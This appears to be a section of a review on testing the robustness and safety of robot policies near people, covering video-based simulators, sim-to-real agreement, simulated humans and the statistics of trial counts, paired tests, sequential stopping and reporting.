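### Simulators that generate video

A newer kind of simulator uses a video model trained on recordings of robots instead of a physics program. The policy receives an image and chooses an action, the model generates the images that would follow, and the policy acts on those. A tester needs only a starting image and doesn't have to build virtual objects or rooms.

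*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) started from the first images of real RoboArena episodes and generated 4,186 videos of eight policies attempting the same tasks. GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, scored each video from 0 to 5. The policies' average scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with their real ratings. With eight policies, correlations this high are not plausibly due to luck. The whole evaluation took about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

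But the result depends on how the AI judge works. Objects in the generated videos are usually stable until the robot touches them, and then some melt or break apart. Jeon and colleagues therefore give partial credit when this happens after the robot has reached the right object. When they counted only full successes, the rank correlation fell to 0.922. It fell to 0.862 when the judge also used the wrist camera's view, where these faults are most common, to decide whether the robot had succeeded. Using a different AI judge lowered the Pearson correlation to 0.944.

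On about 100 videos that people also scored, GPT-4o's scores were roughly one point too high on average. It marked some videos as successes even though nothing in the scene had changed. A judge that overscores every policy by the same amount can still rank them correctly.

RoboWorld has two more basic limits for work near people. Its scale rewards progress but doesn't penalize collisions. It also calculates the arm's position from the policy's commands alone. Someone's shoulder would slow or stop a real arm that pressed against it, but RoboWorld's joint readings would show the arm still moving.

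### The right order with the wrong rates

A simulator can underestimate every policy's success rate and still rank the policies correctly. For instance, unfamiliar images may make every policy miss a few more grasps. Sato and colleagues found this pattern when they tested three policies in a simulated reconstruction of a workspace and on the real robot. The simulator ranked the policies correctly on both tasks, with Pearson correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but its success rates were 7 to 14 points too low in five of the six comparisons. With only 15 real trials per policy and task, one trial changes the success rate by almost 7 points, so the size of the error is uncertain, although its direction was consistent.

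Simulated scores can also be too high. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) tested four types of policy in a video simulator, and the simulated scores tended to be slightly too high on three of four tasks. Testers therefore can't assume that a simulated score is a cautious estimate.

A simulator that gives the wrong success rates can still measure a drop in success correctly if its error is constant. If every rate is 10 points too low, the error cancels when the tester subtracts one rate from the other. If the simulator instead halves every rate, a real fall from 80% to 60% appears as a fall from 40% to 30%, which is half the true size. If a simulator's rates are far too low, weak policies all score near zero and the tester can't tell them apart.

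Safety decisions usually need absolute rates. If a hospital will accept at most one collision in 10,000 tasks, knowing that one policy collides less often than another doesn't show whether either meets that limit. Methods such as SureSim combine many simulated trials with a few real ones to correct the simulator's bias, so they still require real trials.

### Agreement on ordinary scenes may not extend to unusual ones

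Validating a simulator on ordinary scenes tests it where its images and physics are probably most realistic. Wang, Syed and colleagues, for example, used only starting positions similar to those in their video model's training data. This kind of check can't show whether the model would produce a realistic result if someone pushed an unfamiliar object into the scene.

Jeon and colleagues also edited their starting images to look like mines, operating theatres and spacecraft. The policies' scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with their RoboArena ratings, which came from ordinary rooms because nobody had run the policies in a real mine. A simulator whose results were unaffected by the new scenery would have achieved much the same correlation. The policies' ranking remained stable in simulation, but this result doesn't show whether it would do so in a real mine.

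A convincing test also makes the simulated changes in the real scene. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, tested a simulator based on Google's Veo video model this way. They edited photographs of a table to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to pick up. Then they recreated the scenes with matching items around a real two-armed robot. For their best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would lower the success rate least, the cloth more and the new object most. The Pearson correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06, though the predicted rates were again too low.

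They also compared five policies under each change. Predictions were good for the cloth and the toys. With new objects, all five policies did so badly that there was little difference between them to predict. The episodes lasted only eight seconds, and the model sometimes made an object appear from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

Agreement between simulated and real results can also weaken when the policies change. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn partly from recordings of people, compared the two for four training methods on four tasks. The Pearson correlation was 0.971 when the policies had trained only on robot demonstrations and 0.894 when they had also trained on human ones, while the MMRV rose from 0.014 to 0.060. Both correlations are high, but an earlier validation may not hold after a developer switches to a new kind of training data.

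### What validates a simulated person?

Researchers have compared some aspects of simulated people with real ones, and ordinary movement is the easiest to check. *Embodied Human Simulation for Quantitative Design and Analysis of Interactive Robotics* (2026) compared a simulated walker's joint angles with motion-capture recordings and found small mismatches but a realistic gait overall. It also tested whether the walker stayed stable when an outside force disturbed it. Staying upright shows that the simulated body is robust, but researchers would need recordings of people being pushed to show that it stumbles as a person does.

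*Beyond Heuristics* (2026) simulates a person walking while strapped to a robot that assists walking. The study checked how far the strap shifted against the pelvis, using a real person whose data wasn't used to adjust the model. It also checked whether the robot restricted the hips, knees and ankles as it does in real assisted walking. This is good evidence about steady contact that the person expects, but it doesn't cover unexpected contact, such as a gripper bumping someone's wrist.

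Other studies compare decisions instead of movement. *PACT* (2026) gave simulated people personality traits and daily routines. Their daily plans were closer to a real person's when they had that person's traits than when they had generic instructions or someone else's traits. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), 45 participants used AI assistants in a simulated kitchen, and simulated users then did the same. The two groups were similar in most respects, including their trust in the assistant and their feelings about interruptions, but the simulated users spoke to it much more often. A robot that depends on spoken corrections would therefore look better in this simulation than it should. Simulated partners can also make a robot look worse, as in PARTNR, where real people adapted to the robot's mistakes and the simulated partner could not.

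None of these studies compares how simulated and real people react to an unexpected touch or a sudden movement by a robot arm. Zhou and colleagues' trials on a real arm tested whether training with avatars helps a policy, not whether the avatars behave like people. Choromanski and colleagues did simulate a dangerous contact. In the generated video, a robot told to quickly grab a red block touched a human hand beside the block. When they recreated the scene with real props, the robot made the same mistake. This confirmed the policy's behaviour but couldn't show how a person would react, because a prop can't pull away, freeze or push back.

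A simulated person's reactions can decide the outcome of a test. Suppose an avatar withdraws its hand 0.2 seconds after a robot arm turns towards it, while a real person takes 0.5 seconds. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 15 cm in the extra 0.3 seconds, so it could hit a real hand where the simulation showed a near miss.

An unrealistic simulated person can also change how policies rank, because it may affect some more than others. In the crowd tests by Santjoko and colleagues, two policies performed almost equally when pedestrians made way for the robot but very differently when pedestrians ignored it. Until someone measures how people react, a tester can run each policy with simulated people who react early, late and not at all. If a policy does well with all three, its score doesn't depend on a guess about how quickly people react.

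## How many trials does a claim of robustness need?

The number of trials needed depends on the claim. A few dozen can show that a change halves a policy's success rate. Showing that a change does little harm usually takes hundreds, and showing that collisions are rare takes thousands. Tests on real robots typically have 10 to 60 trials per condition (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025, *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*).

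### What three counts can support

In the Waste Sorting task described earlier, Song and colleagues recorded 13 successes for π0.5 in 20 trials, or 65%. Another 20 trials could easily have produced 11 successes or 16. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of experiments. Wilson's version of it is

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

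where p̂ is the observed rate, n the number of trials and z = 1.96. *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, uses this formula because its limits always stay between 0% and 100%, unlike those of the simplest textbook formula. The table shows how slowly the interval narrows.

| Successes | Trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20 | 43–82% |
| 65 | 100 | 55–74% |
| 260 | 400 | 60–70% |

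In the same 20 trials, the robot gave way in all 43 conflicts with the person's arm. If the true collision rate were 6.7% per conflict, the chance of 43 conflicts without a collision would still be (1 − 0.067)⁴³, or about 5%, so a collision rate of about 7% is still consistent with the data. With no failures in n events, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.

To claim that the robot collides in fewer than one in a thousand conflicts, a tester needs 0.999ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes 2,995 conflicts without a collision. At about two conflicts per trial, that takes about 1,400 trials. The demonstrations of this task lasted about half a minute each, so the robot would have to move for around 12 hours, plus the time to reset the table. A single collision would raise the requirement to about 4,700 conflicts.

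A policy that is safe enough can also fail this test by bad luck. One that collides on average once in 2,000 conflicts has half the collision rate the claim allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 conflicts without a collision.

### Trials that share a person or a room

These calculations assume that every trial is an independent sample of the conditions the claim covers. One person carried out all 20 Waste Sorting trials in one room, so the 7% limit applies only to that person in that room. Suppose one visitor in ten moves in a way the policy always mishandles. A tester who works with one person has a 90% chance of missing the problem, however many conflicts they record. Even if 30 different people took part without a collision, the policy could still mishandle nearly one person in ten.

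The room can affect a policy's success rate too. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, tested a shirt-folding policy that also succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. They repeated the test from the same starting positions after someone had reorganised the laboratory, and the policy failed all eight attempts. The interval of 43–82% was for the policy's success rate in the laboratory before it was reorganised.

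Repeated attempts from one starting position also overlap in what they reveal. The full shirt test had 25 trials, five from each of five starting positions, and the policy always succeeded from three of them. A standard correction for such repeats is

effective number of trials = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of repeats per starting position and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. If ρ is 0.5, the 25 trials are worth about eight independent ones. If repeats always give the same outcome, they are worth five.

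Some researchers allow for this. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) ran each simulated scene three times and calculated its intervals by resampling whole scenes, which kept each scene's three repeats together. *CauSyncVLA* (2026) reports an interval of 61–82% for 50 successes in 69 physical trials. As the paper notes, this calculation ignores correlation within tasks and within blocks of trials, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

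### Test seeds and training seeds

A test seed sets the random details of an episode, such as where the objects start. A training seed sets random details of training, such as the order of the demonstrations, so training the same method twice with different seeds produces somewhat different policies. Testing one policy on more seeds measures its performance more precisely but doesn't show how well a policy from another training run would perform.

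Suppose a method's success rate averages p, and the rates of separately trained policies have a standard deviation of σ. With K training runs and n independent episodes for each, the standard error of the average is

√[ σ²/K + p(1 − p)/(Kn) ]

If p is 70% and σ is 5 points, 1,000 episodes with one trained policy give a standard error of 5.2 points. Dividing those episodes among five trained policies reduces it to 2.7 points. Feng and colleagues measured the standard deviation of 0.43 points on LIBERO-Plus by repeating the evaluation without retraining the policy, so retraining could change the score by much more.

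A claim about a training method requires several training runs. A hospital that buys one fixed policy needs to test only that policy, and retest it after each update.

### Comparing results from the same starting scenes

Running the same starting scenes with and without a change, as in LIBERO-MAX, makes a comparison more precise. The McNemar test uses only the pairs whose outcomes differ. If the change has no effect, each of these disagreements is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With w disagreements in one direction and l in the other, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

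p = 2 · Σ C(w + l, j) / 2^(w+l), summed from j = 0 to the smaller of w and l

with a maximum of 1. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if p is below 0.05.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 32 of 40 ordinary scenes and in 24 of the same scenes after a change. If eight successes became failures and no failures became successes, p is 0.008. If 14 successes became failures and six failures became successes, p is 0.12. The success rates are the same in both cases, so readers can't calculate p from a report that gives only the rates.

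A robustness claim requires more than a non-significant result, which may only mean that the test was small. An approximate 95% interval for the drop is

(w − l)/n ± 1.96 · √[ w + l − (w − l)²/n ] / n

where n is now the number of pairs. For the 14 losses and six gains, the drop could be anywhere from −1 to 41 points. In one comparison in *CauSyncVLA*, two versions of a policy disagreed on 41 of 500 scenes, 24 one way and 17 the other. The difference was also non-significant, with p = 0.35, but the interval runs only from about −1 to 4 points. That would be good evidence that a change has little effect.

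A tester needs about 150 pairs of episodes to limit the uncertainty to 5 percentage points either way, if the two episodes have different outcomes in 10% of pairs. Without pairing, the tester would need about 490 episodes in each condition at a success rate of 80%.

The two trials in a pair must start from the same scene. In *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models*, Islam (2026) found that matching episode numbers does not guarantee this when a simulator runs several episodes in parallel. If some episodes end early, the program may assign later starting scenes in a different order. In one run, the second group of four episodes received scenes 20, 5, 22 and 7 instead of 4 to 7. In an invented example, mismatched scenes changed p from 0.109 to 0.00003 and raised the apparent difference between two policies from 15 to 40 points. Islam recommends recording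 which scene each episode used. The study used scripted controllers, and Islam does not claim that published comparisons are wrong.

Testing many changes makes a false alarm more likely. If a tester checks 20 harmless changes separately at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance to at most 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.25%, but detecting real effects then takes more trials.

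### Stopping early

A tester who checks the results after every few trials and stops at the first significant difference will raise too many false alarms. With ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the overall false-alarm rate is about 19%. Adding trials after an inconclusive result and testing again also raises this rate.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues developed a sequential test called STEP to avoid this. Before testing starts, the tester chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable false-alarm rate, and a program works out which combinations of success counts would justify stopping after each trial. The program spreads the permitted false-alarm risk over the whole test. With a 5% limit and a maximum of 500 trials per condition, each step can add at most 0.01 percentage points to the false-alarm rate.

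A policy that cleans up a spill succeeded in 80% of 50 trials with a familiar towel and mug, but 28% with unfamiliar ones. The STEP test would have detected this difference after 8 to 13 trials per condition, depending on the maximum number of trials chosen. Small differences still take many trials to detect. Another policy had to put a carrot on a plate in two sets of scenes that differed in how often other objects were present. Its success rates were 59% and 68%, and STEP was still inconclusive after 100 trials in each set. If those were the true rates, an ordinary fixed-size test would need about 450 trials per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

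### Comparing graded scores

Counting only successes treats a robot that drops the cup at the last moment the same as one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended early stopping to any score between 0 and 1 with a method called N-SCORE. It keeps a running measure of evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials,

new X = old X · [1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)]

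where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies. The weight ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the next result counts, and the program chooses it from earlier results only. For a 5% error limit, the tester stops and declares the new policy better when X reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. If the new policy scores 0.4 higher every time and ξ stays at 0.5, X grows by 20% per pair and passes 20 after 17 pairs.

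In five simulated comparisons with a combined limit of 2,000 episodes, N-SCORE needed 598 episodes using graded scores, while STEP needed 1,280 using only success or failure. On real robots, with a limit of 500 episodes, N-SCORE needed 286 and STEP needed 376. Most of the reduction came from the graded scores rather than N-SCORE's new formula, since an older method for graded scores needed 604 simulated episodes and 260 real ones. One simulated comparison and one real comparison remained undecided with every method.

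A tester could also use N-SCORE for safety metrics, such as the share of time a robot spends within 10 cm of a person, but its guarantee depends on the trials being independent.

### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

SureSim, which Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) present in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, requires n trials run both on the real robot and in a matching simulation, and N more in simulation only. If Y_i is a real score and f_i the simulated score for the same situation, the estimate of the policy's real average is

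(1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i) + [1/(n + N)] Σ f_i

The first sum covers the paired trials and measures the simulator's average error. The second covers all the simulated trials.

One experiment took a policy that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate and tested it with other objects. The real trials drew on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and software built a virtual copy of each from a single photograph. A typical sample had 60 objects tested both on the real robot and in simulation, and 700 more tested only in simulation. The robot attempted each real object from five positions and earned partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. On average, the policy scored 24.6% in the real trials, 18.8% in simulation with the same objects, and 17.5% across all simulated objects. The simulated score for the paired objects was 5.8 points too low, and adding that difference to 17.5%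 gives a corrected estimate of 23.3%.

SureSim's intervals were about 14% narrower than those from the real trials alone. To reach the same precision as testing with only real trials, SureSim needed over 25% fewer hardware trials in this experiment and over 20% fewer in one with π0.

The saving depends on whether the simulator predicts which situations go well. In the tomato experiment, the real scores had a variance of 0.104, but the differences between real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.054. In another test of π0, the real score averaged 98%, which left little variation to predict, and the correlation between real and simulated scores was about −0.05. The differences had a higher variance than the real scores (0.029 against 0.014), and SureSim did no better than real trials alone. The same could happen with collisions, because they are rare and a simulator would have to predict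 which episodes contain one.

SureSim's guarantee covers the average over the kinds of situation the tester sampled, not new people or rooms. It also assumes that the paired and extra situations come from the same distribution, which was only approximately true here because the extra objects came from a separate digital collection. In the successful π0 experiment, the simulated score was 82.0% on copies of the real objects but 77.2% on the extra ones. The formula therefore gives an estimate of about 78%, although the average real score was 82.5%. Which figure is more useful depends on which collection better resembles the objects the robot will handle.

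### Testing in many laboratories

More trials in one room can't replace trials in other rooms. In *RoboArena* (2025), Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues ran the blind paired comparisons described earlier at seven universities that all use the same type of robot arm. Evaluators chose their own scenes and tasks, started both policies from closely matched conditions and scored each policy's progress. They made 612 comparisons among seven policies. To obtain a reference ranking, they also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 episodes.

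Rankings from RoboArena's paired comparisons matched the reference more closely than those from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks. However, the reference came from the same scenes and tasks as the comparisons, which gave RoboArena an advantage.

Even this much data is not enough to rank policies with similar scores. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *AnyRank*, reanalysed RoboArena's results with a method that limits the chance of any mistake in the whole ranking to 10%. After 5,106 trials, it could not separate the top five of seven policies, whose average progress scores ranged from 40% to 46%. The leaderboard's own method always produces a complete ranking, but the order of those policies changed between 2,450 and 5,106 trials. AnyRank also selects which policy to test next, and needed up to 50% fewer trials than other methods with comparable guarantees.

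RoboArena is better suited to ranking policies than to measuring how a particular change in conditions affects them. Atreya and colleagues say it is hard to vary one condition at a time because evaluators choose their own scenes. The policies also run on remote servers, which adds delay. This hardly matters for the mostly static tasks tested so far, but it could matter when a person reaches towards the arm.

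### What a robustness report should state

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the person who designs a task write detailed success criteria before testing and that someone else judge the trials. When three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over on the table, two counted the trial as a failure and one as a success. They also recommend alternating the policies within one session without telling the evaluator which one is running.

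For a robot near people, a report should include:

- the people, rooms, objects and changes that the claim covers, with the strength and timing of each change
- the criteria for success and for a collision
- the number of trials, successes and collisions, the number of occasions on which a collision could have happened, and an interval for each rate
- how many different people, rooms, starting scenes and training runs the trials include
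- for paired tests, the number of disagreements in each direction and how the tester verified that the starting scenes matched
- every change tested, including those without an effect, and the rule for stopping
- where in the task each failure occurred and what the robot did

Knowing how a policy failed can change the interpretation of a low score. In tests by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, one pancake-serving policy completed only 4 of 23 trials, but it flipped the pancake every time and never collided with anything. Another completed 11 of 17 trials and collided in two. The first policy mainly needs to learn to lift the pancake onto the plate. However, observing no collisions in 23 trials is still compatible with a collision rate of up to 12%.
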